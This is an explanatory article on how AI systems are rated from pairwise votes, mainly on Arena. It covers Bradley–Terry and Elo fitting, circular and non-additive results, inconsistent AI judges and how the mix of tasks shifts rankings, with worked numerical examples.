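# Whether a Single Rating Can Summarize What an AI System Can Do

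## What a rating is and how AI systems get one

A rating is a single number that places a competitor on a scale with others. Chess players have had ratings for more than sixty years, and AI systems have had them since 2023. Most of the rated systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The best-known table of these ratings comes from Arena, a website where members of the public compare two answers and vote for the one they prefer.

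A language model can draft a contract, debug a program and explain a poem, and two models may differ in how well they do each. Nobody can compare hundreds of models on everything people ask of them, so a single rating for each is appealing. How far to trust a rating depends on how it was produced and what it will be used for.

### Voting between two answers

Most ratings start from pairwise comparisons, in which someone looks at two things and picks the better one without grading either. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose this method because it is hard to hold thousands of strangers to a common grading standard, but each of them can say which of two answers they prefer.

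The research organization LMSYS launched the site as Chatbot Arena in spring 2023, and a company that grew out of LMSYS now runs it as Arena. A visitor types a request on any subject, and the platform picks two systems and shows their answers side by side, labeled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as "A is better," "B is better," "tie," and "both are bad." The systems' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts toward the official ranking only if it was cast while the names were hidden, so a company's reputation is unlikely to sway the result.

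By January 2024, people had cast about 240,000 votes on 50 systems, with about 90,000 people voting. Arena's (2026) text leaderboard of November 22, 2026, covered 9,241,799 votes and 427 systems. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points. Vicuna-13b, an open chat assistant, had led the first table in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) with 1,169 points but now ranked 393rd.

A single vote is weak evidence of which system is better, because visitors have different tastes and ask for different things, and because the systems are partly random. A language model builds its answer piece by piece, picking each piece at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same request can produce a good answer on one try and a poor one on the next. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two identical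 copies of one system, which may still differ on which questions they get right. A rating therefore has to capture the probability that A beats B over many votes.

That probability also depends on how the random draws used to generate A's and B's answers are paired. Each vote compares one of A's possible answers with one of B's, and sharing the draws changes which answers are compared. Corvelo Benz and colleagues proved that if all the systems shared the same draws, a ranking of three or more systems from pairwise votes could come out differently, even with unlimited votes.

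### The Bradley–Terry and Elo formulas

The share of comparisons a system wins is the simplest summary of the votes, but it counts a win over a weak opponent as much as a win over the best one. This matters on Arena because systems don't all face the same opponents. Chiang and colleagues deliberately concentrated votes on pairs of similar strength, which take more votes to tell apart. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also allows new and leading systems to appear more often than the rest.

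The Bradley–Terry model takes the opponents into account. It gives every competitor a positive strength, *w*, and makes the probability of a win equal to the competitor's share of the two strengths:

P(A beats B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A wins three times in four, which is to say at odds of 3 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the ratio of strengths into a subtraction:

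log [P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = log w_A − log w_B

A competitor's rating is the logarithm of its strength. Calculating ratings doesn't require human voters. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) applies the same formulas to machine-learning algorithms compared on many data sets.

An Elo rating is this same quantity stretched to the scale that chess players use, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

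P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads B by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, so A has a 1/1.56, or 64%, chance of beating B. With a lead of 400 points, the exponent is −1 and the chance is 1/1.1, or 91%. The table applies the formula to some systems on Arena's November list.

| Comparison | Lead in points | Chance that the leader wins |
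|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (1st) and Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 7 | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 4.7 (10th) | 26 | 54% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap system | 91 | 63% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Granite 4.1 8B, a small system | 222 | 78% |

The ratings at the top of the list are so close that the first of 427 systems would lose to the tenth in about 46 votes out of 100.

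The formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every system's rating would not change any prediction, so a rating of 1,527 is meaningful only when compared with other ratings from the same list. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A must lead C by 200, which gives A a 76% chance of beating C. This property, called additivity, is an assumption about the competitors, and actual results can violate it. It is even possible that A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

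The psychologist L. L. Thurstone turned pairwise comparison into a method of measurement in 1927. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published what is now called the Bradley–Terry model in 1929, as a way to rank chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it again in 1952. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised the rating system named after him.

### Fitting ratings to results

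Nobody observes a system's strength directly. Ratings come from running the formula backwards, from results to the numbers that would best explain them.

With two systems, finding the ratings is easy. If A beats B in 64 votes out of 100, the gap is 100 points. Suppose B also beats C in 64 votes out of 100, and A beats C in 70. Two gaps of 100 points would match the first two results but imply 76 wins for A over C, not 70. No three ratings can match all three results. The usual solution is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the ratings that make the whole record most probable. Here, those ratings put A about 83 points above B, and B about 83 points above C, which implies 62, 62 and 72 wins instead of the actual 64, 64 and 70. Each result is slightly off, but every system's total is right. For example, A won 134 votes, and the fitted ratings also give it 134.

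The same procedure works for hundreds of systems, even if most pairs have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of comparisons connects every system with every other. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists this condition among the model's assumptions. If the systems in one group had been compared only with each other, the votes would not determine the gap between that group and the rest.

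*The Leaderboard Illusion* also lists unbiased sampling of the comparisons. Arena does not draw all pairs equally often, so Chiang and colleagues weighted each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing that pair, to produce ratings as if every pair had been equally likely. This correction matters because the Bradley–Terry formula holds only roughly. If it held exactly, any selection of pairs would lead to nearly the same ratings in a large sample.

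Chiang and colleagues add margins of error to the ratings, using a method that remains valid in large samples even where the formula does not fit. LMArena's published rating code, *Arena-Rank*, does the same. In a sample run, it gives Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google system, 1,124 points, with a 95% interval from 1,118 to 1,131. Such an interval accounts for chance variation in the votes and narrows as votes are added, but it does not account for the kind of misfit in the example of A, B and C. If the three win rates stayed at 64%, 64% and 70%, a million more votes would make the estimates of the two 83-point gaps very precise, but the predictions would still be wrong.

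### Updating one game at a time

Chess federations traditionally work in another way. After each game, both players' ratings move by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a draw. The expected result comes from the Elo formula, and the constant K sets how fast ratings change. A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected result of 0.64. If K is 32, that player gains about 11.5 points for winning or drops about 20.5 for losing. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction.

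Updating a rating this way does not require the full history of games, which suits a sport whose players meet all over the world. Recent games also count for more than old ones, so the ratings can follow players as they improve or decline. However, the same games in a different order can produce different ratings.

Arena began with this method. The ratings varied considerably, so for a time LMSYS steadied them by shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders. It then switched to fitting all the results at once. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an LMSYS update from that December, explains that the site had the complete record of votes and that most of its competitors were fixed software that does not improve with practice. The two methods ranked the systems almost identically, but the new one gave better margins of error. People still call Arena's numbers Elo ratings, and they do use Elo's scale,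 but Arena calculates them with a Bradley–Terry fit, in which the order of the votes makes no difference.

That calculation depends on the competitors staying the same, but companies can change a system without changing its name. When LMSYS separated the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, the version from March 2023 rated 1,201 and the one from June rated 1,152. A 49-point gap means that voters should prefer the older version about 57% of the time. LMSYS could not tell at first whether voters really preferred the older version, because the mix of visitors might have shifted over the summer, or the older version might have gained from leaving the site before stronger systems arrived. So LMSYS put the older version back online, and it was still doing well after the first thousand new votes.

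Other adjustments are a matter of judgment. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. In those votes, people favored the answer on the left, and a system had an advantage when the earlier part of the chat came from the company that made it. Arena added a term to the fit for each bias to keep it out of the ratings. Few people would object to those corrections, but Arena also adjusts for an answer's style, and people would disagree about whether a pleasant style is part of quality or a distraction from it.

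### Other kinds of single number

Comparisons are one of three common sources of a single number for an AI system. The second is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, combines a system's results on many benchmarks into one score. An index doesn't require votes, but its creators have to choose the benchmarks and decide how to combine them.

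A number can also come from measuring the system directly. Pretraining loss, which OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026 as a yardstick for limits on AI, measures how badly a system predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. At each point in the text, the system assigns a probability to the piece of text that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A system that always gave the right piece a probability of one in eight would have a loss of 2.08, the natural logarithm of 8. Unlike an Elo rating, the loss does not depend on which other systems exist, though it does depend on the text.

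### Order, prediction and size

People use all of these numbers to rank systems, to predict how a system will do on a particular task, and to say how much two systems differ, often without separating these three uses.

Putting systems in order is the least demanding use of a rating, but ratings can't always do it reliably when systems are close. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of Arena's tables, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in seventh place for the week to November 22, with 1,503 points, while Arena's own page lists it eighth, with 1,502. The systems in seventh to tenth place were within two points of one another, with margins of error between three and nine points, so their order could easily be due to chance.

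A rating may rank AI systems reliably for one kind of work and still predict badly for another. In the same week, Fable 5.2 trailed Gemini 4 Carbon by 24 points on general text and led it by 55 on web development, where Fable 5.2 ran at a slightly different setting. Someone with only the text ratings would expect Carbon to win 53% of comparisons between the two, but the web development ratings imply that Fable 5.2 would win 58% on that kind of work.

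The size of a rating gap is even harder to interpret. An Elo gap corresponds exactly to the odds of winning, but it doesn't measure the difference in ability. If one sprinter finished a tenth of a second ahead of another in every race, the rating formula would put them in the right order and, with enough races, predict the next result almost perfectly. But the gap between their ratings would keep growing without limit as the wins accumulated, while the difference in their speed stayed at about 1%.

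## Circular results and gaps that do not add up

Ratings can describe a set of results exactly only if the gaps between competitors add up. If they don't, the ratings may still put the competitors in the right order but predict some pairings badly, or they may give the wrong order. In the worst case the results are circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, so there is no right order.

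### Transitivity and additivity

Transitivity concerns only who usually wins, meaning who wins more than half the time. It requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. When this holds for every three competitors and no pair is exactly even, there is one order in which each competitor usually beats everyone below it.

Additivity also says how often A must beat C:

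log odds (A over C) = log odds (A over B) + log odds (B over C)

Additive results are always transitive, because log odds are positive for whoever usually wins and two positive numbers have a positive sum. But transitive results are not always additive. For example, if A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, and A beats C in 92%, the ranking is clearly A, B, C. Under additivity, the two odds of 9 to 1 would multiply to 81 to 1, and A would beat C in 98.8% of games. The actual odds are only 11.5 to 1. Careless voting could produce this pattern, since if 16% of voters clicked at random, no system could win more than 92% of its votes.

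No three ratings fit these results, and the best compromise depends on how often each pair plays.

| | Actual result | Fit if all pairs play equally often | Fit if A and C never play | Fit if A and C play ten times as often as the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 90% | 85% | 90% | 79% |
| B beats C | 90% | 85% | 90% | 79% |
| A beats C | 92% | 97% | 98.8% | 93% |
| Rating gap between A and B | | 302 points | 382 points | 226 points |

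A's record against B is the same in every column, yet the gap between them ranges from 226 to 382 points.

In this example the ratings still rank the players correctly. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of three-player games in which they do not. For example, A might beat both B and C in 55% of games, while B beats C in 95%. A is the best player head to head. But the ratings are fitted so that each player's predicted total wins match the actual total, and over 100 games per pair B collects 140 wins to A's 110. The ratings therefore put B 77 points above A, an error that more games on the same schedule would not correct. They predict that B will win 61% of its games against A, when B actually wins 45%.

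### Splitting results into a rating part and a cyclic part

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, showed how to separate the part of a set of results that ratings can capture from the rest. The method works on log odds, and the 90–90–92 example is small enough to work through by hand.

The first step is to convert each win rate to natural log odds. This gives 2.20 for A over B, 2.20 for B over C, and 2.44 for A over C. Reversing a pair changes the sign. Each player's rating is the average of its log odds, counting a zero for the player against itself. A's rating is (0 + 2.20 + 2.44)/3, or 1.55, B's is 0, and C's is −1.55.

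The third step is to subtract the log odds that the ratings predict from the actual log odds. The predictions are 1.55 for A over B, 1.55 for B over C, and 3.09 for A over C. The differences are 0.65 for A over B, 0.65 for B over C, and −0.65 for A over C, which is the same as 0.65 for C over A. These differences form a weak cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, in which each player would beat the next about 66% of the time.

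Combinatorial Hodge theory, the mathematics behind this, treats log odds as flows through a network. The ratings measure how much flows out of each player, and the cyclic part is the flow that circulates. Each player's cyclic entries sum to zero, so averaging cannot reveal them. One can test for a cyclic part by adding the log odds around a loop, such as A over B, B over C, then C over A. In the example the sum is 2.20 + 2.20 − 2.44, or about 1.95. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that Elo ratings can reproduce every win rate exactly if and only if this sum is zero for every three players.

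(Averaging log odds gives slightly different ratings from maximum likelihood, which matches total wins instead. The averages here imply win rates of 82%, 82% and 96%, rather than 85%, 85% and 97%.)

The name "cyclic part" can mislead, because the example has a cyclic part but no circle of winners: A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. A circle appears only where the cyclic part outweighs the rating gaps. Finding a cyclic part in some data therefore shows that additivity fails, but not necessarily that any results are circular.

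In principle, the cyclic part of a set of results can vary in far more ways than the ratings can. Ten players form 45 pairs, and by the dimension counts in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024), ratings account for only 9 of the 45 independent quantities and the cyclic part accounts for the other 36. How large the cyclic part is in real results has to be measured.

### Multidimensional Elo

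Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed a way to put the cyclic part back. In its simplest form, their multidimensional Elo gives each player a rating, *r*, and two more numbers, *x* and *y*:

log odds (A over B) = r_A − r_B + (x_A · y_B − y_A · x_B)

One can picture *x* and *y* as a player's position on a map. Seen from the center, the last term favors A if B lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from A, and B if B lies less than half a turn clockwise. Three players spaced evenly around a circle can therefore each have an advantage over the next. If A, B and C are spaced this way on a circle of radius 0.87, the last term adds 0.65 for each of them against the next, so the formula reproduces 90%, 90% and 92% exactly. More complicated patterns need further pairs of numbers.

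The test used seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival Go program called Zen. Three of these programs beat each other in a circle. A version of AlphaGo with a value network, which estimates who is winning, beat a version with a policy network, which suggests moves, in 70% of games. The policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo predicted the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings, while multidimensional Elo got all three right, with predictions of 72%, 98% and 55%. A close fit is not hard to achieve with three numbers for each of eight programs and only 28 pairings to describe. But ordinary ratings could not have represented this circle with any amount of data.

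A cyclic part also makes a player's rating depend on who else enters. Balduzzi and colleagues warned that copies of a player raise the rating of whoever beats them, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) extends the warning to near-copies. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where each option beats its victim only 70% of the time, all three have the same rating if there is one of each. If two more copies of scissors join and everyone plays everyone, rock rises 113 points above paper, although paper still beats rock 70% of the time. AI companies release many close variants of their systems, so the same thing could happen on a leaderboard if its votes had a large cyclic part. To address this problem, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which weights opponents so that duplicates have no effect.

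### A rating for strength and a rating for consistency

Bertrand and colleagues got by with two numbers per player instead of three. In their system, each player has a strength, *s*, and a consistency, *v*:

log odds (A over B) = v_A · v_B · (s_A − s_B)

If every consistency is 1, this is the ordinary Elo formula. A player with a high consistency more reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. In the 90–90–92 example, strengths of 1.22, 0 and −1.22 fit perfectly if B has a consistency of 1.8 and A and C have 1. On this reading, a given gap in strength affects the results more in B's games than in games between A and C.

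If all the consistencies are positive, the players can be ranked by strength. The same formula can describe circular results, but only when no choice of numbers makes every consistency positive. According to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), multidimensional Elo fixes the ratings first and then models what is left, while the newer method does not force any part of the results to look like Elo ratings.

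The two-number formula can fit any results among three players, so it needs testing on results that were not used to fit it. Bertrand and colleagues took tables of results from many games, hid a fifth of the entries and predicted them from the rest. On average across the games, the two-number system predicted better than both Elo and a multidimensional Elo that used more numbers per player. The improvement was largest in games that experts regard as cyclic, such as Blotto, in which players divide an army among several battlefields without seeing the other side's choice.

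They also fitted the formula to human games, 4.7 million by strong chess players on the website Lichess and 1.7 million from tournaments of the strategy game StarCraft II. The chess consistencies all became positive when the analysis included only pairs with more than 80 games between them, which means the results were transitive even where they were not additive. The StarCraft results did not become as orderly, even with more than 200 games per pair.

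### Where circles occur in games

Circular results seem to be most common among players of middling skill. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares a game's structure to a spinning top. Height stands for skill, and width for the number of strategies that beat one another in circles. Near the bottom, players lose to everyone. In the middle, many styles counter each other. Near the top, players have few weaknesses to exploit, and skill decides most games.

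Their mathematical argument shows how large the middle can be. Suppose each player can use its early moves to signal an identity to the other while both can still win or lose. Then strategies can follow a rule such as "win against number 6, lose to number 8," and any pattern of results becomes possible. Go players can signal at least 1,000 bits this way, so Go contains a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies. No sensible player would adopt these strategies. The proof establishes that such circles exist, but not how often real competitors run into them.

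To test this, Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 artificial players for each of several games, from tic-tac-toe to Go on a very small board. They varied how far ahead the players searched and included some that tried to lose. The real games showed the spinning-top shape, but some games that theorists devised for study, including Blotto, did not. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counts three-way circles in human games from two chess websites and finds the same shape.

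Evidence from board games does not establish that circles will disappear from votes on chatbots' answers as AI systems improve, because the two kinds of contest work differently. A Go program responds to its opponent's moves and can exploit a particular weakness. A chatbot on Arena answers the visitor's request without seeing the other chatbot's answer, so it cannot counter it. Any circles there must come from chance, from judges who compare inconsistently, or from pooling different tasks and voters.

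### Circles produced by chance

Small samples contain circles even when the competitors are equal. If the observed winner of each pair is effectively a coin toss, three systems form a circle in two of the eight possible outcomes, or 25% of the time. Ten equal systems contain 120 groups of three, so about 30 circles should appear by chance. Finding some circles among the nearly tied systems at the top of a leaderboard is therefore no evidence against transitivity.

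*Game Arena* (2026), a study of language models playing games, shows circles disappearing as data accumulate. In one part of the study, eight models played Werewolf, a party game in which a hidden minority tries to deceive everyone else. Random samples of 1,000 games contained two circles on average, samples as large as the full data set averaged 0.047, and the full results contained none. This is one of the few direct tests of language models in a game where they respond to one another, and it found a consistent order.

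In *Elo Uncovered*, an early study of language-model ratings, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) mixed up several of these problems. They concluded that transitivity "is not always guaranteed" when people compare language models. Much of their evidence came from simulations in which A played B, B played C, and A never played C. In one, A beat B 51% of the time and B beat C 75% of the time, yet B finished with 1,454 points and A with 1,434. They had updated the ratings after each game with a K of 1, which changes ratings very slowly. With a K of 16, again averaged over 100 orderings of the games, A finished ahead. So the updating method caused the wrong order, and Chatbot Arena had dropped that method by the end of 2023.

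Boubdir and colleagues' human data came from 400 prompts and covered three pairs of systems. Flan-T5-XXL beat the smaller Flan-T5-XL 64% of the time and Dolly-v2-12b 79%, while Dolly-v2-7b beat Dolly-v2-12b 51% of the time. No three of these systems had all played one another, so the data could not have contained a circular result. The study did establish that the order of close competitors can depend on the settings of the Elo update.

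### Inconsistent AI judges

Developers often replace human voters with a language model, which is cheaper. On a single request, such a judge can prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks systems by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed opponent.

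The judges were two OpenAI models, both now long superseded, and they compared groups of three systems with different gaps in quality. GPT-4-Turbo gave circular verdicts on 4% of requests when the three systems were far apart, and on 8% when they were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo gave them on between 21% and 23% of requests in every group. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce circular verdicts 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was hardly more consistent than chance.

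Position bias, a tendency to favor an answer because it comes first or second, caused some of the circular results. Xu and colleagues showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results. Across 20 systems, GPT-4-Turbo's averaged verdicts contained no circles. When they showed each pair only once, in random order, a few circles appeared. The answers were the same in both cases, so these circles came from the judge and the procedure.

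However, the averaged results were still not additive, so systems changed places in the rankings depending on whether the fixed opponent was Llama-3-70B or Claude 3 Opus. Xu and colleagues therefore let every system play every other and fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the results. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking rose from 95.0% to 96.4% on one measure and from 82.1% to 86.3% on another. The gain is modest, but it shows that a Bradley–Terry fit over many opponents can be useful even where its assumptions fail, because each opponent's peculiarities count for less.

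Another remedy is to improve the judge. *ELSPR* (2025) traces circular preferences to the data used to train AI judges and proposes filtering out the inconsistent examples. This remedy doesn't work for human voters, so their inconsistencies stay in the data.

### What Arena's votes show

Two studies from 2026 tested additivity on votes from Chatbot Arena, and both rejected it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, found a larger cyclic part in the votes than sampling error would explain. This is good evidence that no set of ratings fits the votes exactly, but it doesn't prove that any three systems beat one another in a circle.

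Xing's explanation is that voters pay uneven attention. A comparison may come out near 50–50 because two answers are equally good, or because one is much better in a way that is hard to notice, for example because the other contains a subtle factual error. The Bradley–Terry formula treats both cases as a small gap. Suppose A is the best of three systems but its advantages are subtle, while B's advantage over C is obvious. The fitted ratings may then put B above A even if voters favor the better system in every pair. Bertrand and colleagues' example of A winning 55% and B winning 95% has the same structure, but Xing also explains how human judgment could produce such a result.

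Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyzed about 1.8 million votes on 129 systems from April 2023 to August 2024. They looked for a failure that choice theorists have predicted since 1960. People choosing between two recordings of the same piece of music nearly always pick the slightly better one, because there is nothing else to compare, but taste decides when they choose between either recording and a different piece. Comparisons between near-copies should therefore produce more lopsided results than their ratings imply.

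They sorted pairs of systems by family before looking at the votes, then estimated how much to multiply the predicted log odds for each kind of relationship. The multiplier was 1.37 for two versions of the same system, 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other systems from the same company. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% into 76%. For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes that were not ties, which corresponds to a lead of 105 points. Their results against the same other systems implied 60.3%, or a lead of 73 points.

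The pattern held in separate analyses of English prompts, coding prompts and prompts on other subjects. It also appeared in a smaller set of votes on newer systems from 2025, with multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. The multipliers depend on how one treats ties, because related systems also tie more often. Counting a tie as half a win for each system lowered the multipliers for the older votes to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

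These results count against uneven attention as the main cause. If voters struggled to notice the differences between near-copies, their votes on those pairs would be closer to 50–50 than the ratings predict. Bakshi and colleagues found that the votes were more lopsided than predicted, but they could not tell whether the lopsidedness arises within each vote or from differences among voters. Uneven attention may still matter for other pairs.

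These problems have little effect on the leaderboard as a whole. Correcting for family relationships barely changed the order, and statistical models that allow for circular results predicted new votes almost no better than plain ratings did. Such models do work when preferences are circular. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave each answer a set of numbers instead of one score and reproduced deliberately circular preferences almost perfectly, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. Arena's votes evidently contain little circularity.

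Ratings are least reliable for comparing a new version with the old one, which is the comparison a developer cares about when releasing an update. They understate how often voters prefer the better version, so direct votes between the two are a better guide than the difference between their ratings.

### How well Elo predicts when its assumptions are false

A false assumption matters only as much as the errors it causes, and a method that relies on one can still make smaller errors than a more realistic method. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) argues this using data on chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, the board game Renju, the card game Hearthstone and Chatbot Arena.

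First they showed that the assumptions are false. They split each data set in half, extracted extra information about the players from one half, and checked whether it improved a Bradley–Terry fit to the other half. If the formula held, the extra information could not improve the fit. It improved the fit in all eight data sets, although for Arena and Hearthstone their first choice of extra information revealed nothing, and they had to use one that could pick up circular patterns.

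Then they had several methods predict each game from the games before it. The table gives the average error for some of the data sets. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the method gave to the actual result, so lower is better, and guessing 50% every time would score 0.693.

| Data | Games per player | Elo | Eight numbers per player | Separate win rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
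| Renju | 50 | 0.604 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

Tang and colleagues divided each method's error into two parts: the error that would remain even with the best possible settings, because the formula is wrong, and the error added by learning the settings from limited data. Using more numbers per player reduces the first part and increases the second. In Renju and StarCraft, most players have only a few dozen games, so the simple method has less total error even though its formula is wrong. In Hearthstone, where the "players" are 27 types of deck with thousands of games each, the richer methods have less total error.

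Arena is the odd case, because eight numbers per system predicted no better than one even though it has more games per competitor than any of the others, enough to make the error from estimating the extra numbers negligible. Even in hindsight, eight numbers fit the results hardly better than one. The departures from additivity on Arena are real but too small to make much difference to the average prediction.

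That defense covers predictions about the kinds of pairings that occur, but it does not guarantee that the ratings put players in the right order. Tang and colleagues proved that if everyone plays everyone equally often, fitted ratings rank players by their average win rate. This order is correct as long as a better player does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. If some pairs play more often than others, the ratings are no longer guaranteed to give the correct order.

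Their counterexample has five players. The second-best would beat the third-best in 60% of games, but the two never meet. The third-best plays only the weakest player and wins 99% of the time. The second-best almost always loses to the best player and beats the fourth-best 70% of the time. Since the fourth-best beats the weakest only 51% of the time, those two get nearly equal ratings, and winning 99% against one raises a player's rating far more than winning 70% against the other. The third-best player ends up about 640 points above the second-best, yet the ratings perfectly predict the results of every pairing on the schedule. In a simulation of 10,000 games, the margins of error were far from overlapping, so a reader could not have told from the ratings that the order was wrong.

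Arena's weighting of votes brings its ratings closer to those an even schedule would produce, but it cannot supply results for pairs of models that have never been compared. Predictions for those pairs rely entirely on additivity.

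## How the mix of tasks changes the ranking

A rating calculated from many kinds of task describes how systems compare on one particular mixture of those tasks. If the share of each kind changes, the ratings can change even though the systems have not. On Arena, the mixture depends on what visitors happen to ask.

### Two worked examples

Suppose A wins 70% of its comparisons with B on coding and 30% on writing. If 80% of the votes are about coding and the rest are about writing, A wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%, or 62%, of all votes. The table shows the Elo difference between A and B for this and other mixtures.

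| Share of votes about coding | A's overall win rate | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 147 |
| 80% | 62% | 85 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 38% | −85 |
| 0% | 30% | −147 |

Each of these ratings is correct for its own mix of tasks, and collecting more votes would not settle which one is right. Someone who only writes code should choose A, even if the published ratings are equal or B's is higher.

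With three systems, mixing tasks can also produce a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In the next example, each kind of task has a clear ranking, and the higher-ranked of any two systems wins 90% of the time on that kind of task.

| Kind of task | Ranking | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A, B, C | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Writing | B, C, A | 10% | 90% | 90% |
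| Mathematics | C, A, B | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| All three in equal parts | None | 63% | 63% | 63% |

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same effect in elections, where voters who each have a consistent ranking can produce a circular majority. Here every system wins 63% of its votes against one rival and 37% against the other, so the fitted ratings are all equal. They predict an even contest on every task, although the better system on any given task has a 90% chance of winning, which corresponds to a lead of 382 points. Equal ratings can therefore mean either that the systems are equally good at everything or that their large strengths and weaknesses cancel out.

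The tie also depends on each subject having an equal share of the votes. If coding made up half of the votes and the other two subjects a quarter each, A would lead B by 47 points and B would lead C by 47. B would come first if writing made up half instead, and C would come first if mathematics did.

Mixing tasks can break additivity without creating a circle. Suppose ratings fit the coding votes perfectly, with A beating B 90% of the time, B beating C 90%, and A beating C 98.8%, while all three systems are equal on writing. In an even mixture of the two tasks, the win rates are 70%, 70% and 74%, but additivity would require A to beat C 84% of the time. The writing votes have the same effect as the careless votes in the earlier 90–90–92 example. So votes can fail to be additive even when voters judge every answer consistently.

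### What pairwise votes cannot reveal

The same overall win rates can often come from different mixes of tasks. Suppose half of all tasks rank three systems A, B, C, the other half rank them C, B, A, and voters always choose the higher-ranked system. Each pair of systems then splits the votes 50–50. The same happens if half of the tasks rank them B, C, A and the other half A, C, B, or if the three systems are identical. Pairwise totals cannot distinguish these cases, but asking voters to pick the best of three answers would. B would never come first in the first case, C would never come first in the second, and identical systems would each come first a third of the time.

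*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for a standard statistical model of choice. In the model, each option's value varies randomly from one choice to the next, and the values of two options may rise and fall together, as they would if both suited the same tasks. With three options there are only three pairwise win rates but four unknown quantities, so infinitely many solutions fit equally well. The problem remains with more options. The paper also proves that choices among three options determine the solution completely. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), cites a similar result for hidden types of voter, which can be identified from rankings of three or more answers but not from pairwise votes.

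Bakshi and colleagues had language models act as judges, choosing among three answers. If one number per system explained the choices, adding a third answer would not change the odds between the first two. But when the third answer came from a near-copy of one of the two systems, it took votes mostly from that system and shifted the odds between the original pair by about 10%. The shift was smaller within a single prompt, and clear for only two of the four judges. Part of it therefore seems to come from pooling prompts, since related systems tend to do well on the same ones.

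These limits apply when nobody knows which task each vote came from. Arena records the prompts, so researchers can sort the votes by subject and fit separate ratings. Differences within a subject may still go unnoticed. Bakshi and colleagues let ratings vary across 20 topics, and votes between related systems were still more lopsided than the ratings predicted. But 20 topics is a coarse division of everything people ask.

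### How much Arena's rankings differ by subject

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 into 53 subjects. About 30% of the prompts concerned software or AI, which probably reflects who visits the site. They ranked the systems by win rate within each subject and compared each ranking with the overall one. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance, applied engineering, and servers and storage, but 0.76 for simple questions, 0.70 for the visible parts of websites, and 0.60 for data processing and analysis.

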